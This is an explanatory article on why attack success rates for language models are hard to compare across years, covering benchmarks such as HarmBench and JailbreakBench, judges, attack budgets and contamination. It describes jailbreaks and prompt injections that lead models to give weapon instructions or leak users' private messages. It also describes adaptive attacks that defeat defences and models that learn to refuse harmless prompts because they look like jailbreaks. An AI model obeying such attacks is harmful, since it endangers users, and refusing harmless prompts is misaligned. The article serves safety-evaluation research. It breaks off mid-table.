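# Comparing adversarial robustness scores over time when the attacks change

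## What is a robustness score, and why can it move when the model has not changed?

Adversarial robustness is an AI system's ability to behave as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it misbehave. For large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, researchers measure it by attacking a model many times and counting how often the attacks work. Developers publish these counts when they release a model, and readers tend to compare this year's figure with last year's. But testers replace their attacks from year to year, and a figure can rise or fall for that reason alone.

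The two main kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and enters a prompt written to make the model produce content it would normally refuse to produce, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model will read for a user, such as a web page or an email. If the injection works, the model follows the hidden instructions as if the user had given them, and may forward the user's private messages to a stranger. Injection matters most for agents, which are models with access to tools such as a browser or a mailbox.

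### How testers produce the number

A tester first chooses goals, which are the harmful requests the attacker wants fulfilled, stated plainly and without disguise. (Some papers call them seed prompts, base prompts or behaviours.) The tester then applies a collection of attacks, the attack suite, to those goals and sends the resulting prompts to the model. A judge (a person, a simple rule or another model) marks each reply as a success or failure for the attacker. Finally, the tester combines these verdicts into one figure, usually the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of goals or of attempts on which the attack succeeded. A lower ASR means a more robust system.

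Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, an early attempt at a standard test, write the ASR of an attack method g against a model f for a goal y as

ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) Σ c(f_T(x_i), y)

Here x_1 to x_N are the prompts that the attack method produces for the goal. The term f_T(x_i) is the model's reply to x_i, cut off after T tokens (words or pieces of words), and c is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Only f describes the model, and the tester chooses everything else in the formula. The tester also chooses how many tries the attacker gets, what safeguards surround the model, and how to combine results across goals, none of which appear in the formula.

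### What a score depends on besides the model

The difficulty of the test depends on its goals. Mazeika and colleagues found considerably higher ASRs on goals that came with a passage of supporting context. The number of goals affects how precise the score is, and most public sets hold only 100 to 500. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Position*, a critique of current safety testing, that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 goals, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 42% to 58%.

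The choice of attacks can matter far more than that. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the attacks that an automated attacker sent directly through chat, and on 3.77% of attacks hidden in content that an agent was processing, a rate about 75 times as high. Attacks can also be static or adaptive. An attacker fixes a static attack before the test and uses it unchanged on every system, but revises an adaptive attack in response to the particular system or defence.

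A threat model describes the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and attack budget, which is the number of attempts or queries, or the amount of computing power or time, allowed per goal. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives one model's ASR as 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last figure would have been about 99%. Presumably some targets were much harder than others, so a score at one budget can't be converted into a score at another by simple arithmetic. Not all developers report scores at several budgets. In VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents, Anthropic gave results for its Opus 4.8 model at different numbers of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5.

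Automated judges disagree with each other and with people. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), another standard test, compared six of them with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 prompts and replies. A judge that matched strings of text agreed with the experts 56% of the time, and the best judge, a general-purpose language model with a custom prompt, agreed 90.7% of the time. Beyer and colleagues ran two popular judges over more than five million replies and found gaps of up to 25% on specific attacks. One reason for the disagreement is that researchers mean different things by success. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test from an industry consortium, lists three meanings in the literature: the model does not explicitly refuse, it makes a substantive attempt, or it delivers what the attacker wanted.

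Settings that seem minor can also change the score. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack against one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, under six plausible set-ups. Five gave ASRs between 71% and 85%, but the sixth, which left out the system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), gave 47%. Safeguards around the model are settings too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports injection tests on the earlier Opus 4.8 in coding tasks. Without added safeguards or extended reasoning, 17.44% of attempts succeeded. With extended reasoning on and a second system checking what the model's tools returned, 2.09% did.

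The score also depends on how the results are aggregated. In the same coding test, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5 with reasoning on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. For another model, Claude Mythos 5, adding safeguards lowered the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41% but raised the number of scenarios with at least one success from eight to eleven. The counts are small and the difference may be noise, but readers would draw opposite conclusions about the safeguards depending on which measure they saw.

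Some testers calculate a score by subtracting one rate from another. Maple and colleagues report a Resilience Gap, the safe-response rate without attack minus the safe-response rate under attack. Across eight models, the rate of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% without attack to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. Three of the larger models had negative gaps, so they gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that a model may refuse a prompt because it looks like a jailbreak, regardless of what the prompt requests.

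### One attack, one model, two benchmarks

HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both published in 2024, tried to standardize how robustness is measured, which varied from paper to paper, but they made different choices about how to measure it.

| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 510, of which 110 involve images | 100, each with a harmless request on the same topic |
| Attacks | 18 methods in the first evaluation, run through a common pipeline | Open to submissions of any kind |
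| Length of reply | 512 tokens | 150 tokens |
| Judge | Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned for the job, plus text matching for copyright | Llama-3-70B with a custom prompt |

Mazeika and colleagues fixed the reply length because they found that length alone could change the ASR by up to 30% under earlier judging rules. They count a reply as a success if the model clearly tried to do the harmful thing, even if, for example, its code contains errors. This is meant to separate a model's willingness from its competence. Chao and colleagues standardised the defences but left the attacks open because, in their view, a proper test of a defence needs attacks tailored to it. They also report the average number of queries per attack, where it is clear how to count them.

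The two benchmarks share one optimisation-based attack, and both teams ran it against the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Mazeika and colleagues report an ASR of 31.8%, while Chao and colleagues report 3%. The second team noticed that its figures for this attack were lower than earlier ones and attributed this mainly to harder goals and a more conservative judge. The shorter replies may also have contributed. If the same tenfold drop appeared over two years and two model releases, it would look like a major advance in safety.

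### Why testers cannot keep the same attacks

A tester could avoid much of this by freezing the whole procedure. That works for the goals, the judge and the settings, at least for a while, but it works badly for the attacks because developers respond to them. Chao and colleagues found that a popular jailbreak template failed on every goal against OpenAI's GPT models, and thought it likely that OpenAI had patched its models against it. After Chao and colleagues published their own collection of attack prompts, the success rate of another attack on the GPT models fell to about 5%, again probably because of patches. Published prompts can also end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. Maple and colleagues therefore keep their attacks secret, as a held-out attack set.

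Old attacks also stop revealing differences between models. Anthropic retired one injection benchmark in 2026 because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the published success rates of the attacks they used, partly because some attacks are several years old and newer models may be less susceptible to them. Meanwhile, people invent new attacks, so a suite that never changes will eventually give every new model a high score for resisting attacks that few attackers still use.

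The systems change as well. The replacement benchmark that Anthropic adopted covers agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface, which the old one did not. Longer interactions also need their own tests. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built 21 scenarios in which an automated attacker reads the defending model's replies and changes its approach each round. When they scored only the attacker's first turn, the ASR was between 0% and 1%, so a test limited to single prompts would have found almost no successful attacks in those scenarios.

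### The missing cells

Changing the attack suite can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose a developer reports an ASR of 40% for a model on last year's suite and 45% for its successor on this year's suite. The successor looks slightly worse. But when someone runs the old model on this year's suite, with the same goals, budget, judge and settings, its ASR is 70%.

| | Last year's suite | This year's suite |
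|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 70% |
| Successor | not run | 45% |

The published comparison went from the top left cell to the bottom right, so it mixed two changes. The newer attacks added 30 points to the old model's score, and replacing that model with its successor, on the same attacks, took away 25. The five-point difference accounts for the entire apparent decline.

The comparison also depends on the empty cell, the successor's score on last year's suite. If that score were 15%, the successor would beat the old model by 25 points on both suites, and it would be fair to call it more robust to these attacks. If it were 40%, all the improvement would be on the newer attacks. If it were 55%, the successor would do worse than the old model on the older attacks, and which model is more robust would depend on which attacks one expects to face.

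The first thing to check is sampling error. If the runs are treated as independent samples of 100 goals each, the margin of error on the difference between two scores is about 14 percentage points either way. The five-point decline would have been too small to interpret even if the suites had been identical. The 25-point improvement is well outside the margin.

If testers run the same model on both versions of a test, as with the old model here, they can use it as an anchor to link the two sets of scores. Anthropic did something similar when it changed injection benchmarks. It ran both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the new one, and reported that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. This fills the right-hand column of the table, the more useful column if only one is available. But testers can fill in cells only while the models they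 need are available and unchanged. Maple and colleagues lost two of the ten models they had chosen when a hosting company changed its catalogue soon afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues warn that a commercial model used as a judge can change without notice, or be gone in a year.

### Three claims that one number has to carry

People use robustness scores to support at least three claims, and evidence that establishes one may be of little use in judging the others.

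The most modest claim a robustness score can support is that a system resists known attacks. A static suite tests this directly, and the result is useful because many attackers copy what they find online. The result holds for the attacks in the suite and perhaps for similar ones.

A stronger claim is that the system would resist a capable attacker, someone who studies it and keeps trying. Chao and colleagues point out that attacks built for an undefended model and then replayed against a defended one give only a lower bound on the worst case, and that bound can be very loose. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports adaptive attacks that got past 12 recent defences, most of them with an ASR above 90%. Averaging over attacks can also mislead, because a capable attacker does not pick attacks at random. If a suite holds 50 attacks, of which 49 always fail and one works on every goal, the average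 ASR is 2%, but anyone who has the working attack succeeds every time. Such an attack is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats a system's safeguards across many harmful requests. Real results are less extreme, but Mazeika and colleagues found that every model they tested had poor robustness against at least one attack.

The public cares most about whether there is less harm in the world, and the ASR is a weak guide to that because it can overstate or understate the danger. One member of the HarmBench team searched Google for ten minutes per goal on a sample from a widely used older set, and found the answers for half of the goals. A jailbreak on that half gives an attacker little that a search engine would not. Anthropic also notes that its test attackers optimise directly against the scenarios and get many attempts, whereas real attackers usually do not know the details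 of their target and risk detection each time they try. But a low ASR can still mean a lot of harm, because one injection on a public page reaches every agent that reads it. An injection that works once in 500 readings, on a page that agents read 100,000 times, would succeed about 200 times. The damage would depend on what those agents can access, which the ASR does not measure.

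## When can two attack success rates be compared?

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2025) sets out conditions under which two ASRs can be compared. It starts from the point that an ASR is an estimate. A tester who attacks a model with 100 goals usually wants to know how often attacks of a certain kind would succeed on goals of a certain kind, rather than just on those 100. Statisticians call this quantity the estimand, and two ASRs are worth comparing only if their estimands are worth comparing.

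Chouldechova and colleagues use the analogy of a drug trial. If researchers compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, adding more patients would not make the comparison valid, because the patients on the old drug had an extra year in which to die. The paper finds that mismatches of this kind are common in published jailbreak research.

To pin down the estimand, a tester has to specify the success criteria s (which replies count as a success for the attacker), the goal distribution D (the population of harmful requests from which the test's list is a sample) and the attack conditions C (what the attacker may know, use and spend). The estimand is then

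α = P[s(R, y) = 1]

where y is a goal drawn at random from D and R is the reply that the attacker gets under C. In practice the tester has only stand-ins: a judge for s, and a list of goals for D.

Two attack success rates (ASRs) can be compared only if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence: the values of α they are meant to measure must be comparable, so that a difference between them would bear on the claim at issue. The second is measurement validity: each ASR must be a sound measurement of its own α. A larger sample ensures neither, because it only narrows the margin of error around whatever the test measures.

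Chouldechova and colleagues apply the conditions mainly to comparisons between systems and between attack methods. Their most useful argument for comparisons between dates, made in an appendix, is that repeating the same procedure is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. A developer may have trained the newer model on the test in the meantime, which would make the repeated test unfair. Sometimes a fair test even requires different procedures. For example, testing for toxic speech in Canada would need different prompts in English and in French, under one shared definition of toxic speech. By the same reasoning, this year's attack success rate may still be comparable with last year's if the attack suite has changed.

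### What has to stay the same between two dates

Success criteria change over time because the rules they are based on change. One large jailbreak study drew its 160 goals from AI companies' usage policies, and OpenAI has revised its policy several times since. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the study's ten goals on political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. One clearly violated the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly permitted. If a developer relaxes its policy and then judges replies against the new version, its ASR will fall even if the model's replies stay the same.

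The mix of goals matters just as much. In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues report results for 11 kinds of harm, with 24 goals each. Without any attack, the eight models gave unsafe replies to 1.56% of the goals about violent crime and 20.31% of those about sexual content. Under attack, the rates were 16.67% and 17.67%. The Resilience Gap, which is the rate under attack minus the rate without it, was 15.11 points for violent crime and −2.64 for sexual content. A tester could therefore make the gap vanish by replacing violent crime with sexual content, while using the same models and attacks. Nobody has a principled way to match the difficulty of goals across topics. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a novice's test in one subject and a graduate's test in another.

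Comparisons over time depend on how the tester defines the attack conditions, C. If C is a fixed list of attacks, replacing an attack changes α. A tester can also define C as "any technique published by the date of the test, with up to 100 attempts per goal", in which case the suite has to change every year to keep matching the definition. The fixed list is useful for measuring whether a model has improved against those attacks, and the moving definition for measuring how exposed each system was in its own year. To claim that the newer model is more robust, the tester still has to run both models on the same suite.

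### One try against 392

The number of attempts is the part of C that testers most often leave unmatched, and its effect is easy to derive. Suppose a single attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 90 attempts | 392 attempts |
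|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.6% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 60% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The last column comes from a 2023 study in which Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They reported an ASR of 89% for their own attack and 31% for an established optimisation-based attack. Their method drew eight replies to each goal under each of 49 sampling settings, 392 replies in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The rival attack got one reply per goal. A goal with a 1% chance of success per attempt would almost certainly count as a success for the first attack and a failure for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have tried 392 of the 500 candidate prompts that the optimisation attack produces on its way to the final one.

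They then tested how much of the 89% came from the settings and how much from the retries. They sent 100 goals to two sizes of Llama 2 and sampled 49 replies to each goal under each of the 49 settings. When they counted one reply per goal, the ASR stayed near 20% under almost all settings. When they counted a goal as a success if any of its 49 replies succeeded, the ASR rose steadily with temperature, which controls how random the replies are. The one-reply average stayed flat even though the chances of success changed for individual goals. At higher temperatures, many goals became less likely to succeed on a given try, but more goals went from practically no chance to a slight one, which is often enough with 49 tries.

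In a further test, they sent the plain text of 160 goals to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a very high temperature and with no jailbreak. The judge counted at least one reply as a success for 83% of the goals. In the study that supplied those goals, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on the same model, with about 50 tries and a different judge. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and these figures are of historical interest only, but any score from repeated attempts still needs a baseline in which the tester repeats the plain request equally often.

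The formula applies to a single goal, not to an average over goals of unequal difficulty, as the earlier figures for Claude Opus 4.5 suggested. If every goal has a 1% chance of success per attempt, 100 attempts give an ASR of 63%. If 2% of the goals have a 50% chance and the rest have none, the average chance is still 1%, but 100 attempts give an ASR of 2%. The formula also doesn't hold for adaptive attacks, whose chances of success change as the attacker learns. Testers therefore have to measure how the ASR grows with the number of attempts, and compare two dates at the same number of attempts or, better, over the whole curve.

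### Budgets, settings and luck

Several papers from 2026 try to make attack success rates comparable. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives every attack the same number of calls to the target model. Every attack has to call its target, and a tester can count the calls even when the model is closed, but can only guess how much computing power a closed model uses. The paper's measure, ASR@B, is the share of goals that an attack achieves within B calls.

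Researchers reran 11 attacks on 200 goals from HarmBench, with up to 100 calls per goal. Against Llama 3.1 8B, a tree-search attack had a success rate of 60.5% after five calls, compared with 43.5% for a repeated-sampling attack. After 100 calls, the rates were 91.5% and 96.0%. With 200 goals, that 4.5-point difference is just inside the margin of error for two independent samples, so it is safer to conclude that the tree-search attack's 17-point lead disappeared than that it reversed. Either way, reporting results at only one call budget would have given a misleading comparison of the two attacks.

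Attacks that make the same number of calls can still use different amounts of computation. The attack that needed the fewest calls in the study, 3.9 on average, made heavy use of a second model to rewrite its prompts. The ranking also depends on the judge. He and colleagues built their own attack and report that it succeeded on 85% of goals against GPT-5 within 20 calls. But they scored it with a different judge from the one they had used for the other 11 attacks, so it cannot be ranked against them.

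Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a much larger swing. Against Vicuna 7B, an older open model, an attack that uses fiction scored 32% with one reply per goal, and an attack that rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25. When both attacks were allowed five replies, the fiction attack scored 66% and the rewriting attack scored 16%. The change in the number of replies explains only part of this, because they also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one. The test used only 50 goals.

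Most attacks have internal settings, and researchers usually publish the result for the best one. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran one encoding-based attack under 36 settings on 100 HarmBench goals.

| Model | Best setting | Average over settings | Goals lost to at least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 81% | 16% | 100% |
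| Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 3% | 43% |

Each column corresponds to a different attacker. The first knows in advance which setting works best, the second picks one blindly, and the third tries them all. A developer could accurately report 100% for Mistral 7B one year and 16% the next by switching columns. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal recommend publishing all three figures. The third needs care in comparisons over time because it can rise but never fall as the tester adds settings. It is also a best-of-36 score, so the earlier points about repeated tries apply to it.

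Even with the budget and settings fixed, a second run gives a different result. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) ran one attack search three times against the same undefended model and compared which goals each run achieved. The correlation between runs averaged 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When the graders marked identical replies twice, the correlation was 0.93. Most of the noise therefore came from the attack, so more careful grading would not help much. A tester who runs a search once per model per year cannot tell a modest improvement from chance variation.

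*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) found more inconsistency in judging. It asked a judge for ten verdicts on each jailbreak and counted a success only if all ten were "harmful". This lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. In one case, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 cut the ten-verdict ASR from 86% to 32%. At temperature 0 the judge's verdicts did not vary, so the number of verdicts made no difference. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because the graders in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* took majority votes, which reduce the effect of inconsistent verdicts. Some tests in *The Great Pretender* also used only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moves the score by ten percentage points. The attacks still ranked in the same order, so this randomness is a bigger problem for comparing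 absolute scores from different sources than for ranking attacks within a single test.

### The same models in a different order

A change in conditions can alter the ranking of models as well as their scores, because it does not always affect every model equally. In tests by He and colleagues, GPT-4o was the most robust of three models against one attack and the least robust against another, with the same goals, budget and judge. After 100 calls of repeated sampling, GPT-4o had an ASR of 54.5%, while OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models had ASRs of 92.0% and 71.0%. After up to 100 calls of tree search, GPT-4o had an ASR of 85.0%, and the gpt-oss models had ASRs of 58.0% and 22.5%. These gaps are far too large to be sampling error.

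The length of the interaction can have the same effect. The broadest recent data come from Cisco, which sells AI security products. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each, and with a separate collection of multi-turn attacks in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. GPT-5.4 failed on 2.74% of the single prompts and 24.68% of the multi-turn attacks. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite failed on about 34% of the single prompts but 7.89% of the multi-turn attacks, the lowest multi-turn rate of the 15 models. Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate was 18.10% on single prompts and 73.35% on multi-turn attacks.

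Two of the models are successive versions from the same developer, so the figures can show what happens when a tester changes the test conditions between releases.

| | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |

On single prompts, GPT-5.4 did slightly better than GPT-5.2, by a margin that sampling error does not easily explain. In the multi-turn test the two models did about the same, and the difference is well within the noise. Someone who compared GPT-5.2's single-turn score with GPT-5.4's multi-turn score would wrongly conclude that failures had become five times as common, while comparing GPT-5.2's multi-turn score with GPT-5.4's single-turn score would wrongly suggest that they had fallen by almost 90%.

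The data warrant caution because Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's own evaluation process without rechecking them, chose prompts partly because they tended to succeed, and tested the models without the filters used in finished products. The two tests also differ in more than the number of turns, so it is risky to attribute a change in a single model's score to multi-turn pressure alone. The change in the models' ranking is harder to dismiss because all 15 models faced the same two collections, though a judge that errs more on some models than on others could produce some of it.

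### What a fallible judge does to the score

Everything so far concerns conceptual coherence, and one could satisfy it completely and still get a wrong answer because the judge makes mistakes. Call the share of truly successful attacks that the judge recognises its true positive rate, TPR, and the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes its false positive rate, FPR. If the true success rate is α, the judge will on average report

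E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The first term is the real successes that the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for α gives a correction:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. Attacks succeed against both systems half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of the replies from each correctly. For system A, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, so the expected ASR is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. For system B, the rates are 0.90 and 0.30, so the expected ASR is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. Correcting each score with that system's own error rates gives 0.5 for both, but using one system's rates for the other would not.

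Now suppose A is last year's model and B is this year's. A developer that keeps the same judge, goals and attacks will report a 14-point deterioration that did not happen. This could easily occur in practice, because a new model may write differently from its predecessor. A judge that learned to recognise flat refusals may misclassify a reply that declines the dangerous part of a request and helps with the rest. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for compliance, an error they rarely made with other models. In the same body of work, two judges ranked Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in opposite orders. The ASR was 24% for Haiku and 40% for Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a judge built on ChatGPT.

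Such a reversal does not always happen. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks on three models with three judges, and Vicuna had the highest overall ASR under each judge. But the scores for some attacks varied greatly between judges. Requests translated into languages with little training data had an ASR of 96.0% under a judge that looks for refusal phrases and 2.7% under a language model with detailed scoring instructions. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. No judge was the strictest on every attack. The fiction-based attack had an ASR of 0% under the third judge, a trained classifier, and 37.3% under the language model.

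The choice of judge can distort comparisons even between closely related models. Beyer and colleagues found that the gap between two popular judges varied by up to 24% from model to model, although all four models were derived from Mistral 7B.

Repeated attempts make a judge's false positives more damaging. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts, and its errors are independent, then over 50 attempts it will flag at least one for 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5%, of the goals on which every attempt failed. A developer that raised the budget from one attempt to 50 between two releases could therefore see the measured success rate rise from 1% to about 39.5% for a model that never complied. Nguyen and colleagues give this calculation as an illustration, but one of their experiments shows a similar effect. They sent Llama 2 each of 50 unchanged requests 100 times and counted a request as successful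 if the judge flagged any reply. The success rate was 100% with the phrase-matching judge, 80% with the classifier and 50% with the language model, while an informal reading by one of the researchers gave about 42%. The same problem may well have inflated the 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues obtained from bare requests, since high temperatures tend to produce incoherent text that judges misclassify.

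### A correction that gives a negative number

To use the correction, a tester needs to know the judge's error rates, and few benchmarks publish them. MLCommons does. Maple and colleagues report that their judge, an ensemble of language models, missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. This gives a TPR of 0.836 and an FPR of 0.379. The benchmark's overall rate of flagged replies under attack was 18.65%, so the corrected rate would be

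α = (0.1865 − 0.379) / (0.836 − 0.379) = −0.42

An attack success rate cannot be −42%. The formula is sound, so its inputs must be inconsistent. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe replies and 83.6% of unsafe ones would flag at least 37.9% of all replies, but this judge flagged only 18.65%. The published error rates therefore cannot hold for the benchmark as a whole. If the judge does catch 83.6% of unsafe replies, its false positive rate can be at most 18.65% across the benchmark and at most 11.08% on replies to unattacked goals.

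The mismatch most likely comes from the sample on which the team measured the judge's errors. It contained 859 replies from 15 goals, 10 attacks and 12 systems, whereas the benchmark used 264 goals and eight systems. Two of the benchmark's attacks were missing from the sample. Nine people labelled the first 40 replies, and one person labelled the rest. If the sample had more borderline replies and fewer plain refusals than the full benchmark, the judge would have looked less accurate on it than it was in general use. Maple and colleagues caution that the judge's errors may vary by attack, type of harm and system, and that the absolute rates are not precise.

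One might hope that the errors cancel when a tester subtracts one rate from another, as in the Resilience Gap. If TPR and FPR are the same in both conditions, the difference between the two reported rates is

(TPR − FPR) × (α₁ − α₂)

If the judge has the same error rates in both conditions, its false alarms cancel when one attack success rate is subtracted from the other, and the difference has the right sign. Its size is still wrong, because the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. With the published error rates, that factor would be 0.457, and the reported gap of 7.57 points would correspond to a true gap of 16.6 points. But those rates failed a basic test, so 16.6 is no more reliable than 7.57. If the error rates differ between the two conditions, even the sign can be wrong, as with systems A and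 B.

The ratio of two rates is even less reliable. MLCommons grades each system by dividing its unsafe-reply rate by that of a reference system, and Maple and colleagues expect the division to cancel part of the error the two rates share. Suppose the true rates are 20% for a system and 5% for the reference, and the judge has a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.10. The measured rates will be about 25% and 13.75%. The true ratio of 4 would earn the grade "Poor", but the measured ratio of 1.8 earns "Fair". False positives raise the lower rate proportionally more than the higher one, so the systems look more alike than they are.

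A workable correction would need people to label a random sample of each system's replies from the benchmark itself, both with and without an attack. It would also make the estimates less precise, because dividing by TPR − FPR divides the margin of error by the same number. If that number is 0.457, the margin more than doubles, and uncertainty in the error rates themselves would widen it further.

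### Why testers should keep the replies

Better judges keep appearing, so a series of scores that runs for several years will probably have to change judge. The benchmark *GuidedBench* (2026) shows why switching is attractive. It reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and traced many of the discrepancies between them to judges that had no criteria for the particular question. *GuidedBench* supplies written guidelines for each question, which cut the variance between different judges by at least 76.03%. Judges that agree can still share a mistake, but there is much room to improve accuracy. On the labelled replies in *JailMeter* (2026), only 52.68% of the attacks that HarmBench's method counted as successes had succeeded.

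When the judge changes, new attack success rates can't be compared with old ones unless the new judge also scores the old replies. Suppose a developer reports an ASR of 30% for one model, adopts a stricter judge, and reports 20% for the next model. If the stricter judge gives the first model's stored replies an ASR of 18%, the apparent ten-point improvement was due to the judge, and the second model did slightly worse. Beyer and colleagues point out that judging takes little computing power compared with running the attacks. Rescoring also works after the old model has gone offline, because it needs only the stored replies.

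Rescoring stored replies can't always correct an old result. Many attacks, including the procedure of He and colleagues, stop as soon as a judge declares success. If the old judge stopped an attack at a false alarm after three of 100 calls, nobody can know whether one of the other 97 would have succeeded. A stricter judge will mark that goal as a failure for the attacker and make the old model look safer than it was. If the attack used the judge's verdicts to choose its next prompt, the old judge also influenced every later reply. In such cases, the tester has to rerun the attack if the old model is still available, or else report the rescored figure as a lower bound.

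Chouldechova and colleagues note that most of the problems they describe cannot be fixed afterwards without very detailed records. They had to run new experiments for their own paper because existing logs were not enough. A usable record would include every attempt in order, including the failures, with the full reply, the model's settings, the old judge's verdict and the reason the attack stopped. People should then label some replies from both dates, because the new judge may classify last year's style of refusal less accurately than this year's.

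## What does training on published jailbreak prompts do to the scores?

Good records let a tester rescore last year's replies, but the tester cannot tell from them whether the developer has since trained its new model on last year's attacks. Training on published attacks is common. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), for example, the first round of training used 1,000 prompts from three public collections, including 400 from WildJailbreak, a large set of jailbreaks. The second round used 2,000 harmful prompts, 1,200 from public collections and 800 from the team's own automated attacks. A model trained this way should score better on tests that use similar prompts, but whether it is also better protected depends on what it learned from the training prompts.

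### Four things a model can learn

A jailbreak usually consists of a goal and a disguise, and an attacker can change either one separately. A model that learns to refuse jailbreaks may have memorised the exact prompts. It may have learned the goals, so that it recognises a request from the test in any disguise. It may have learned a family of attack, such as role-play or translation into a rare language, and resist that family even when the goal is new. Or it may have learned features common in jailbreaks, such as a long preamble or an invented persona, and refuse any prompt written in that style.

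| What the model learned | Old suite | New suite | Real protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prompts | Better score | No change | Only against people who paste a published prompt |
| Goals | Better score | Better if the suite reuses the goals | Covers those requests and perhaps similar ones |
| Family of attack | Better score | Better if the suite includes the family | Covers the family, whatever the goal |
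| Look of a jailbreak | Better score | Better if the new attacks look like the old ones | Stops conventional jailbreaks, but also blocks harmless prompts |

All four improve the score on the old suite, so that score doesn't show which of them occurred. Learning a family helps a defender most. Learning the look is the most misleading, because the ASR is measured only on harmful requests and so doesn't include the harmless ones that the model now refuses. Learning the look is also one possible reason why three models in the MLCommons benchmark gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it.

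Public goals are also unusually easy to learn. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) measured how similar the goals are within HarmBench and within AdvBench, an older set of 520 goals that many later tests have borrowed from. More than 45% of the goals in AdvBench were nearly identical to another goal in the set. At a looser similarity threshold, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of a same-sized sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, 16% at that threshold, but this was still over four times as many as in its mathematics sample. Many goals also use openly incriminating phrases, and refusals by the ten models tested depended heavily on such wording. A model trained on these goals could therefore learn to refuse their wording without getting much better at identifying harmful requests.

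### An experiment with HarmBench

In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how much of the apparent progress in robustness comes from exposure to a public test. They tested ten models using 13 attack methods and 200 HarmBench goals, and attack success rates were much lower for some of the newer models than for the older ones. But HarmBench had been public since early 2024, so developers could have trained the newer models on it.

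The team checked this in two ways. It wrote new goals, filtered them to remove any that resembled HarmBench's in wording or meaning, and ran the same 13 attack methods with them. It also simulated exposure by fine-tuning two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, directly on HarmBench. If exposure explained the progress, the fine-tuned models should have become about as robust as the newer ones, which in this comparison were OpenAI's o1-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Averaging the published results over the 13 attacks gives these ASRs:

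| | HarmBench goals | New goals |
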